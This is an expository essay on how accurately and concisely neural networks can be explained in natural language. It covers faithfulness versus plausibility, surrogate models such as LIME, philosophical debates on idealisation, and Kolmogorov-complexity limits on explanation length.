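# The limits of natural-language explanation of neural networks

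## What it means to explain a network accurately

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. Such networks translate text, recognise faces, write software and hold conversations, but the people who train them can rarely explain in any detail how the networks do these things. Interpretability research, which many writers call "explainability", tries to describe the inner workings of a trained network in terms a person can understand, often in ordinary sentences. Like any summary of something complicated, such a description may be clear but wrong, or right but too long to follow. How far it can avoid both faults depends on what it describes, what "accurate" means, and who reads it.

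### Weights, activations and features

A network consists of simple units, called "neurons", arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. It then passes the result to neurons in the next layer. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

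The *weights*, including the constants, are the numbers that a network learns in training and then keeps fixed. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer while it processes one input, so it changes with the input. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents some property of the input or of the computation, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture. Sometimes a single neuron carries a feature. Dario Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that early researchers found wheel neurons and car neurons in vision networks, but that most single neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers therefore have to infer most features from indirect evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to how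 physicists inferred subatomic particles.

Training produces the weights by repeated correction. When the network makes an error on an example, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over more examples, billions of them for a large model. No one decides that a particular weight should be 0.37 or writes down a reason for it. Amodei contrasts this with a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function.

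Explaining a network is difficult even with full access to it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point in the computation. Biologists have no comparable access to the organisms they study. But researchers still lack an account of the algorithm that the network's arithmetic carries out.

### The thing to be explained

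Some networks are small enough to write out in full:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 3)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network has one input, x, and one layer of two ReLU neurons, and its output is the first neuron minus the second. Up to x = 0.5, both neurons and the output are 0. Between 0.5 and 1.5, only the first neuron is above 0, and the output rises with slope 2. Past 1.5, both neurons rise at the same rate, so the output stays at 2.

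An explanation of this network may have any of three *targets*: its input-output behaviour, its activations or its weights. These are easy to run together, and a second network shows why one should not:

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(3 − 2x) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

For every x, g gives the same output as f, but g starts from 2 and subtracts, while f starts from 0 and adds.

| Input x | Neurons of f | Neurons of g | Output of both |
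|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 and 0 | 1.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

A description of the behaviour fits both networks equally well, but a description of the activations fits only one of them. Different weights can also produce the same activations. If f had a third neuron with an input weight of 0 and a constant of −5, that neuron would output 0 for every input, and changing the constant to −6 would not change any activation or output. So the weights determine the activations, and the activations determine the behaviour, but one cannot in general infer the activations from the behaviour or the weights from the activations.

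### True, complete and close

The sentence "the output never exceeds 2" is *true* of f, meaning that nothing in it is false, but it leaves almost everything about f unspecified, since a network whose output is always 0 also satisfies it. An explanation is *complete* if a reader could recover the whole chosen target from it. "The output is 0 up to x = 0.5, then rises with slope 2 until x = 1.5, then stays at 2" is true and also complete for the behaviour, and anyone who knows what a slope is can understand it in one reading. It is not complete for the activations, because it is also true of g.

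In 2013 Kulesza and colleagues varied both properties, soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"), in the explanations that came with a recommendation system. They found that completeness was important for participants to form an accurate picture of how the system worked, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). A later review of the field, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), keeps the pair and divides completeness into how much of the internal dynamics an explanation covers and how well it agrees with the outputs. The three-part statement about f agrees fully with the outputs but covers none of the internal dynamics.

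The explanation "the output keeps rising with x" is roughly right in the middle stretch and false outside it. A more precise version, "the output is 2x − 1", is exact between 0.5 and 1.5, but at x = 3 it predicts 5 and the network gives 2. Many useful explanations are neither strictly true nor complete, and the relevant property for them is a third one, closeness. An explanation is *close* if its predictions differ from the network's output by no more than a small, stated amount. Someone who read the graph of f a little carelessly might put the corners at 0.6 and 1.4 and draw a straight line between them. That description is false, since the output at 0.6 is 0.2 and not 0, but it is never wrong by more than 0.2.

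A stated amount of error means little without the range of inputs and the way of measuring. If x always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the explanation "the output is 2x − 1" has no error. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the average error is 0.25 and the largest is 1. If x is unrestricted, the error has no upper limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add, crediting Nora Belrose, that one also needs a given metric. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) express the same idea as a condition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. When each component of the network is rebuilt from its explanation, the distance d between the rebuilt component and the original must be at most ε. Whoever wants the explanation chooses both d and ε, and may count errors only on natural inputs or also on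 cases where an experimenter has altered the network.

Philosophers seldom needed this third sense because, as *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) notes, general accounts of good explanation assume that the explanation is true. Machine learning cannot assume this, because its explanations are often approximations by design. A common technique is to build a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the network, and examine that instead. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, LIME, which varies an input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a linear model to the results. Applied to f, LIME would return "2x − 1" close to x = 1 and "2, whatever x is" close to x = 2. Each explanation is correct near the point where it was fitted but wrong beyond the corner at x = 1.5.

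### When an accurate description explains

Full accuracy alone is easy to achieve. Gilpin and colleagues observe that one can give a perfectly complete explanation of any network by revealing all its operations and parameters. For f, that means four numbers and a subtraction, which is hardly worse than the three-part statement. For ResNet, a standard image classifier when they wrote, it means some 50 million weights and about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. At one operation a second, a person would need more than three hundred years to classify one picture. Compressing the list would not help either, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark of compression in general, it isn't obvious that a zip file gives anybody more understanding than the original did.

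A description is *explanatory* for a given reader when they can use it to predict new cases, say what would have changed the result, and understand why the result occurred.

Prediction is the easiest of these to test. Experimenters give people an input and an explanation, but not the model, and count how often they guess the model's output correctly. This score is called *simulatability*. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a known flaw in it: an explanation can reveal the answer. When the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" in an explanation strongly suggests that the label is "contradiction". At the extreme, the explanation could consist of the label, and people would score perfectly without learning anything about the model.

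An explanation may need to do more than predict a network's outputs. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which surveys philosophy, cognitive science and social science, finds a recurring view that people explain by contrast, asking why one output occurred rather than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) goes further, requiring a mechanistic explanation to give a continuous causal chain from cause to phenomenon as well as testable predictions.

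The three-part statement about f does well on the first two counts. It gives 2 for x = 7, and it implies that lowering x from 7 to 2 would change nothing while lowering it to 1 would halve the output. It doesn't explain why the output flattens. That requires a description of the neurons: *one neuron is twice the distance x has gone past 0.5, the other is twice the distance past 1.5, each is 0 before that point, and the output is the first minus the second*. This sentence is true, short, and complete for the activations and weights as well as the behaviour. It also supports predictions about damage. If the second neuron is removed from f, the output keeps rising with x instead of flattening, whereas removing the second neuron from g doesn't change the output for large x.

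All of this depends on the reader. A diagram of how relevance flows back through a network's layers may be clear to the network's developers but, as Lyu and colleagues say, meaningless to its users. The reader's purpose matters too. A rough intervention requires less precision than a safety guarantee, and an explanation fitted to one person's question may leave out what another needs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

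Explainability researchers usually call accuracy *faithfulness*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they separate it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other, and Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each case. A copy of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. An explanation made by asking the audience how they would have decided and repeating their reasons back to them is perfectly plausible but has nothing to do with the model.

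An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Pruthi and colleagues created a similar situation in a 2020 experiment, described in Lyu's survey. They trained a model to put almost no attention on words like "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. Attention here is a set of internal scores, one for each word, that people often read as showing which words mattered. Users who looked at these scores could easily conclude that the model was unbiased.

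Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations help people in their work does not show it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

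The definition leaves "reasoning process" undefined, and Lyu and colleagues report that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers mostly define it by whatever test they use. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of these tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample, since different algorithms can sort a list through different steps and still return the same result. The networks f and g, with two neurons each, are another counterexample. It therefore seems better to follow Ayonrinde and Jaburi and use two terms. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that the intermediate values it implies, layer by layer, match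 the model's activations over some stated range of inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation, and call it a "unicorn". They argue that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition, which means the two must disagree on some inputs. They propose that researchers instead measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of input, and so seek close explanations rather than true and complete ones. This is sound practical advice for large language models, but they assume too much in arguing that strict faithfulness is impossible, because an explanation need not be an approximation. The sentence about the two neurons of f, for example, loses no information. For a network with billions of weights, the argument needs a further premise about how short an exact description can be, and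 that premise may hold for some networks and targets but not others. The open question is for which targets, senses of accuracy and readers an explanation can be both explanatory and fully accurate.

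## Whether leaving out detail makes an explanation false

Before Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin (2018) argued more bluntly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model. If the surrogate were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. So an explanation of a model that people still need must misrepresent that model somewhere.

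Rudin wanted courts and hospitals to use models simple enough to need no surrogate. One of her cases is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether police will arrest a defendant again, and which requires more than 130 factors. She reports that a model with three rules, about age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well. Her recommendation may be sound even if the argument about faithfulness fails.

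### Testing the argument

The argument depends on what "equal" means. Take f, the two-neuron network whose output rises from 0 to 2 and then stays flat. Replace its first neuron, ReLU(2x − 1), with 500 neurons of the form

p · ReLU(q(2x − 1))

where each neuron has its own irregular p and its own positive q. A positive q can move outside the ReLU without changing the result, so the 500 neurons together give the same value as the original one, provided that the products p × q add up to 1. Do the same with the second neuron. The result is a network h with 1,000 neurons that gives the same output as f for every x. Written out, h is a list of 3,000 untidy numbers.

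The three-part description of the graph is completely faithful to the behaviour of h, but it doesn't equal h, because nobody could recover the p's and q's from it. Rudin adds that if a perfect explanation exists, the original must already have been interpretable. That is true of the function h computes, but not of h as its owner would find it.

Her argument does hold when the target is the weights. An explanation that lets a reader recover all 3,000 numbers is the network in another notation, and its minimum length depends on the network's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces those numbers. The point about redundancy is also right, since the owner of h could throw the network away and keep the sentence. But a description can make a network unnecessary without being wrong about it. The remaining claim, that nobody has a readable description that matches a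 large image or language network on every input, is empirical. It is true so far, but it doesn't follow from what an explanation is.

Rudin's second complaint, which she considers more important, is that a surrogate can agree with the original almost everywhere and still use completely different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A rule that mentions race could therefore predict the scores well but be wrong about how COMPAS computes them. She suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions". The error in this case would come from adding a false claim about what the model uses, not from leaving out detail.

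### Omission and idealisation

An explanation can depart from the full facts by *omission*, leaving something out while everything it does say is true, or by *idealisation*, including something false because the falsehood helps.

Some descriptions in physics only leave out detail, while others also distort it. Describing a gas by its temperature and pressure leaves out the position of every atom. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, also treats the molecules as tiny elastic spheres that never attract one another. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's remark that "there are no such molecules". *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) illustrates the difference between omission and distortion with the map of the London Underground, which leaves out detail but also straightens tunnels that are seldom straight.

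A saliency map omits detail, because it highlights the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier but doesn't show how the classifier used them. LIME produces an idealisation, because its surrogate represents the network as if it calculated a linear equation.

Whether an explanation is an idealisation, which says something false, or an omission, which only leaves out detail, can depend on its wording. "The output is 2x − 1" is an idealisation because it is false of f. Adding the range and the size of the error turns it into an omission, "For x between 0 and 2, the output is never more than 1 away from 2x − 1", which is true and conveys nearly the same picture. So leaving out detail does not make an explanation false, and a false explanation can often be corrected by adding a clause.

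An omission can still mislead if it lets the reader assume something false. Rudin shows the saliency maps for one photograph of a dog under two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the maps are almost identical. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think it explained why the network recognised a husky. Rudin complains that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label.

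### Whether understanding needs truth

Philosophers disagree about what a falsehood contributes to an explanation when it helps. Michael Strevens, in a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, holds that a good idealisation distorts only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target". Physicists can check this for the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes that molecules do not interact. They can derive a more exact equation by adding as many terms for the interactions as they like. Sullivan notes that these terms shrink almost to nothing at low pressure and high temperature. A competent reader therefore learns from the false assumption that interactions hardly affect the pressure in these conditions, which is true. At high pressure interactions do affect it, and physicists use a different law.

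Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its makers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The distance matters when the question is who caused the pollution. The assumption put too much blame on farms, and the makers had to abandon it.

Elgin and Angela Potochnik give falsehoods a larger role in explanation. Fleisher retells Potochnik's example of vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modeling it as a repeated game in which two players each choose whether to help the other. The model assumes that bats always meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions are false of real bats, and the factors they distort do make a difference. Potochnik thinks biologists need the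 distortions because the real factors would hide the one causal pattern they want to see.

Other philosophers think understanding requires truth. Some of them, including Kareem Khalifa on Fleisher's reading, hold that understanding why something happens means knowing an explanation of it, and nobody can know a falsehood. They can accept the gas law as a teaching tool and say that its false assumption only makes the calculation easier. The student understands that squeezing a gas raises its pressure and that molecular attraction hardly matters, and both are true.

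This reply needs a way to separate the true parts of a model from the false ones, but *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models do not divide this way. Strevens's own theory is also unfinished. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens (2017) uses examples from population genetics to argue that existing theories need an addition to handle idealisations that work by taking a limit, such as an infinite population.

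LIME raises the same difficulty as the bat example. Its false assumption of linearity can't be separated from the rest of the explanation, because every number in its output comes from fitting a straight line. Still, the view that explanations must be true is easier to defend for networks than for bats. Anyone with access to a network can run it on new inputs and measure how far the straight line is off, whereas nobody can rerun evolution with an infinite population. The false model then comes with a true statement of its error, which a user can rely on.

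### Surrogate models as scientific models

Fleisher applies the philosophy of idealisation directly to Rudin's challenge. He calls the challenge the "rationalization objection" and restates it in what he considers its strongest form:

1. The surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the network.
2. It is imperfectly accurate in representing the network.
3. A surrogate with both faults probably gives no significant degree of understanding.

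He grants the first two premises, and he agrees with Rudin that a readable surrogate with perfect accuracy would make the network unnecessary. He disputes the third premise because the gas law has both faults and people learn from it.

He adopts an account on which a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. Idealisations help by making a model simple enough to follow, marking factors that make no difference, and directing attention to one pattern among many. He argues that LIME does all of this. When it greys out most of a photograph, it represents those regions as having exactly zero influence. This is literally false, but the user learns that the regions hardly mattered. In one case, a LIME explanation showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the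 background. The classifier had learned a coincidence in its training pictures and would have failed on pictures where it didn't hold.

Fleisher concedes that simplicity alone proves little, since anyone can invent a simple false model. Sullivan presses exactly there. In her view he shows that methods like LIME aim at successful idealisation, and leaves open whether they achieve it. To find out, one needs a test, and she derives several from Strevens's idea that the simplified model must still entail the result. Write b for the network and e for the surrogate. The strictest rule about outputs is

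b(x) = e(x) for every input x

A surrogate could pass this by luck or by using the wrong features, as the race rule for COMPAS might. So a different rule checks the features themselves. Let X be all the features of an input, and let Y be any subset of those that the surrogate marks as irrelevant. Then

b(X − Y) = b(X)

must hold, meaning that the network's decision stays the same when someone removes the supposedly irrelevant features. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and LIME gives debt a large weight and the applicant's postcode a weight of zero. If the refusal turns into an approval once the postcode is gone, the zero was a plain error and not a harmless idealisation. Either rule also has a looser version, in which it need only hold with a probability above some threshold.

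Sullivan finds that the leading methods do badly. In a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method reached nearly 85% agreement with the network, and LIME often scored lower. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that they could hide a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the feature-removal rule itself. She also points out that physicists know where the gas law stops working, while most people who receive an explanation from LIME don't know where that explanation stops working.

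Fleisher is right that a false surrogate can produce understanding, and Rudin's objection fails as a general principle. But Sullivan's reply leaves the burden on whoever offers a particular explanation. The wolf classifier shows how small that burden can be. A developer who suspects the snow can paint it out and see whether the label changes. (The test isn't entirely clean, since the network needs something in place of the snow, and the replacement may have effects of its own.)

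### Patterns that tolerate errors

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives reasons to doubt that an explanation with a known error rate is only a stopgap until someone finds the exact one. Dennett was defending the reality of beliefs, but he begins with six frames of printed dots. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, so it shows five black bars. He calls this pattern "bar code". A program then adds random errors, at a different rate in most frames.

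Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. In the cleanest frame, with 1% noise, about nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900, so the frame can be transmitted exactly with the instruction "bar code" and roughly 90 bits of exceptions. At 50% noise, listing the exceptions eliminates the saving. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, the bars are real even in a frame with many wrong dots.

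People can then describe the same frame differently. Someone who needs an exact copy gives the pattern and every exception. Someone who needs to know how much noise there is, but not where it is, gives "bar code with 25% noise", which is also strictly true. For other purposes, "bar code" is enough.

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones treats the dots as a plain bar code with noise and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found further order in that noise and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time, but has to work much harder for each prediction. At even odds and one dollar a bet, Jones gains about 34 dollars in a hundred bets and Brown gains 90. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones ends up slightly ahead. Neither is making a mistake. The better pattern to use depends on how much calculation each prediction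 takes and how dangerous an error is, so a person screening thousands of network outputs for oddities may sensibly accept an error rate that would be reckless in a parole hearing.

A user can trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong if they know how often it fails and allow for that. Jones does this with a pattern that fails far more than 10% of the time. Rudin remarks that an explanation with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time and so cannot earn trust. Her remark holds when the user doesn't know the error rate, or when a single error would do too much harm.

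Dennett's criterion doesn't answer her complaint about COMPAS, however, because a pattern is always a pattern in particular data. A rule that mentions race could compress the list of COMPAS scores, and so describe a real pattern in them, without describing anything in the calculation that produced them. Learning about the calculation requires looking for patterns in its intermediate values too.

### An exact recipe that explains little

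A description can also be accurate without being an explanation, even when it is a short program rather than a list of weights. Dennett mentions in a footnote that he could send someone the short program that generates his computer's "random" numbers, and the recipient could reproduce the entire series, but the digits would look just as random as before.

A network's training code, training data and random seed together fix its final weights exactly, as long as the machine performs the arithmetic in the same way each time. The seed is the number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples. This recipe is true, and in principle it is complete for whatever we want to explain about the network, since anyone can follow it and obtain the network. But a reader cannot tell from it what the network will do with a given photograph without training the network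 and testing it.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think we can understand a neural network through the code that defines it. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand those lines and can change them to build something new. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew no one who felt they understood how it told a cat from a dog.

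They explain the gap by arguing that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which doesn't compress well. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but centuries of instructional books have not reduced Go to a manageable set. What people know about balloons is similarly irregular: they are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store facts like these. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

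Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with temperature and pressure, at least for brains. A few averages describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each cell in a brain may be unique, with a history that goes back to birth. If trained networks resemble brains in this respect, an explanation loses much more by leaving out individual neurons than by leaving out individual atoms.

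The learning rule leaves much unexplained. Nearly the same code could train a classifier of dogs or of tumours, so the rule can't explain what is peculiar to either. It also contains no reference to snow, so someone had to examine the trained network to discover that the wolf classifier relied on it. LIME's linear model, though false, was more useful for that than the exact learning rule. Once the reliance is known, the rule can explain how it arose, because the training photographs of wolves happened to contain snow.

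They also set a very high standard for understanding a trained network. It requires a description from which engineers could write the network directly, without training. Their argument makes it plausible that no compact description could meet that standard for image recognition. It doesn't rule out short, true answers to narrower questions, such as why a picture got one label rather than another.

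### What a mechanistic explanation must contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set conditions that neither the recipe nor LIME would meet. An explanation counts as mechanistic, in their definition, if it is

- *model-level*: about the network itself, and not the software around it that chooses words or calls other tools;
- *ontic*: about things really present in the network, and not fictions that help the reader;
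- *causal-mechanistic*: a step-by-step account from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps;
- *falsifiable*: open to refutation by some possible result.

These conditions handle the COMPAS case well, because an account that names the wrong cause fails however well it predicts. The ontic condition is harder to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with those that use idealisations, but they also hold that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, and that a maximally precise one would capture a lot of noise. Treating that noise as absent would be a fiction, which the ontic condition rules out, so the condition seems to require anyone who gives an approximate explanation to report its error.

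The ban on gaps raises a similar problem for explanations that omit detail. One explanation of h is "One group of neurons gives twice the distance x has gone past 0.5, another group gives twice the distance past 1.5, and the output is the difference." This is true and explains the graph of h, although it doesn't describe any of the 1,000 neurons individually. It implies only two intermediate values, and the network has a thousand. To test its explanatory faithfulness, someone must first decide how to map the thousand values to the two, and a permissive enough mapping could let a poor explanation pass.

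The conditions depend on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no translation could make understandable to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true and invite others to formalise and prove it, but they maintain that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless some version of it holds. That seems too strong if success includes true but partial explanations. Even if a classifier used many concepts that no human will ever grasp, a person could discover that it also used snow to recognise wolves, describe this correctly and fix it.

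## Why an exact explanation cannot always be short

A partial explanation can be as short as its author likes, but the length of a complete one depends on how much information is in the thing being explained and on what the reader already knows.

### The size of the weights

A language model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards. At 16 bits per weight, its weights contain 112 billion bits. English prose is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, and a word has about six characters, counting the space. Conveying the weights exactly in prose would therefore take about 19 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 142 years to read them.

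Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, use a reading rate of about 4 billion bits a year, which would cut the time to 28 years. But that rate assumes about 7 bits per character, so the text would look like random keystrokes, which nobody can read as fast as prose. Memorising the weights is even less realistic, since the record they cite for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or 233,000 bits.

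These figures are upper limits. A list of the weights is already a complete explanation, so a complete explanation never has to be longer than that list. It may be much shorter, as it is for the behaviour of the 1,000-neuron network h. A network's training code, data and random seed also describe it exactly, so their combined length is another upper limit.

### The shortest program

A lower limit requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on how someone happened to write the network down. Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure. Write b for the function that a network computes, and K(b) for its complexity:

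K(b) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs b(x) for every input x

The same definition works for a piece of text. A text that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no such program. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand records can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the record itself.

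The choice of programming language makes little difference for large objects. A program written for one language can run in another with a translator in front of it, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator. No algorithm can compute K in general, which is a bigger drawback. Finding a short program for b proves that K(b) is no larger than that program's length, but there is no general method for proving that a shorter program doesn't exist.

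An English explanation can also count as a program if some fixed procedure can use it to compute the network's output for any input. If the explanation is complete for the behaviour, its length in bits is then at least K(b) minus the length of the procedure.

### How much follows from the definition

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function, e, that imitates b. The main theorem is that an explanation with no error must have a complexity of at least K(b). The proof is short:

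1. Suppose that e and b agree on every input. Then they are the same function.
2. The shortest program for e therefore also computes b, so K(b) is no larger than K(e).
3. It follows that if K(e) is smaller than K(b), then e and b disagree on at least one input.

This is correct and follows almost directly from the definition. It is also a sound version of Rudin's argument that a perfect surrogate would equal the original, because Rao compares functions rather than lists of weights. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the exact explanation of any particular network has to be long. K(h), for instance, is tiny, and nobody knows the value of K for a large language model.

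Rao also derives results about approximate explanations, but several of these are weaker than they look. One theorem shows that if an explanation is simpler than K(b) allows, its largest error is at least the gap between some correct output and the nearest other possible output. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means at least one mistake. If a network can output any real number, there is no nearest other output, so the theorem does not rule out arbitrarily small errors.

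The claim that a simpler explanation must have some error can fail when the error is averaged over the inputs that occur in practice. Suppose a network outputs 0 on every input that users ever send and follows a very complicated rule on all others. The explanation "the output is 0" then has an average error of zero and is far shorter than K(b). Rao argues that this is impossible because one could rebuild the network from the short description and a list of corrections, which together would be shorter than K(b), but the list of corrections need not be short. Someone who cares only about realistic inputs may therefore have an exact explanation much shorter than the theorem suggests.

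Take a function that answers yes or no to every string of n bits, with each answer chosen by a coin flip. With n = 20, the full table of answers takes 1,048,576 bits. An explanation could list the first 60% of the answers and say "no" for the rest. It would need only some 630,000 bits and would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, which is 20% of all inputs. This rules out Rao's claim that, for almost every such function, every explanation up to nearly the length of the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

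The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that any one of them does well. There are about 2^k explanations of k bits, and the chance is at most about 2^(−0.18 × 2^n), so the product is small only if k is below about 18% of the length of the table. With that correction, the proof still shows that for n = 20, no explanation much under 189,000 bits is likely to be right on even three quarters of the inputs. A random function has no pattern to exploit, so even a rough explanation has to be long.

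Networks with smooth outputs are a less extreme case. If the output can't change faster than some fixed rate, one can divide the space of inputs into small cubes and list one output for each. With ten divisions per input, three inputs give 1,000 cubes and a hundred inputs give 10^100. Rao takes this to show why models with many inputs are so hard to explain, but the number of cubes only sets an upper limit on the length of the description. The average of a hundred numbers, for example, can be described without listing any cubes. The paper also claims a lower limit for every smooth function, but a function that always outputs 0 is a counterexample, since one short sentence describes it exactly.

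### Why a good model may need a long explanation

These theorems give no reason to think that K is large for networks people actually use. Suzuki and Wang offer one based on how well the network performs. They argue that if the correct outputs are complicated and a model predicts them well, that complexity must be somewhere in the model, and a complete explanation has to include it.

Their result applies to models that give probabilities. Write Q(y | x) for the probability that the model assigns to output y when the input is x. The *log-loss* is −log₂ Q(y | x), where y is the correct output. It is 0 bits if the model is certain of the correct output, 1 bit if it gives that output a probability of one half, and 3 bits for a probability of one eighth. Write C(y | x) for the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The inequality is then

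log-loss + length of the explanation in bits ≥ C(y | x) − small terms

The explanation must be completely faithful, which means that a fixed program, the *interpreter*, can calculate the model's probabilities from it to any precision.

The proof constructs a message in two parts, from which a receiver who already has x can work out y:

1. The sender writes out the explanation and marks where it ends.
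2. The receiver runs the interpreter on the explanation and obtains the probability of every possible output.
3. Both of them divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, with lengths equal to the probabilities.
4. The sender picks out the correct segment by giving a binary fraction that lies inside it. A segment of length one eighth needs about 3 binary digits, and in general the number of digits is the log-loss plus a few more.

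The message and the fixed instructions for decoding it together form a program that produces y from x. This program can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is C(y | x), and this gives the inequality. The small terms are a constant for the decoding instructions and a logarithmic term for marking the end of the explanation. The logarithmic term is about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits.

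Averaged over inputs and correct outputs, the inequality implies that four conditions cannot all hold:

- the environment is complex, so that the correct outputs have high complexity on average;
- the model performs well, so that its log-loss is low;
- people can understand the explanation, which requires it to be short;
- the explanation is completely faithful.

Shortness is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, and an impossibility proof needs only a necessary condition. Suzuki and Wang argue that the proof also rules out long explanations that people could follow because they are regular, like the million repetitions of "01", because a regular explanation always has a short equivalent, which the inequality rules out. The argument also covers activations, since one can define them as part of the output.

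They do not use the complexity of the true rule that links inputs to outputs, because it can be enormous for reasons that make no practical difference. Suppose we start with a simple set of probabilities and move a tiny amount from one output to another that takes a very long program to specify. The exact probabilities are now very complex, because anyone who had them could find that output by looking for the discrepancy. But a model that ignores the change still predicts almost perfectly, and a short explanation describes that model completely.

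### How much the inequality requires

A model of a complex environment can still have a short explanation. If the correct output is a record of 1,000 fair coin flips, its complexity is about 1,000 bits. But the best possible model also has a log-loss of 1,000 bits, and "every sequence is equally likely" explains that model completely. The inequality requires a long explanation only when a model predicts well outputs that no short program could produce.

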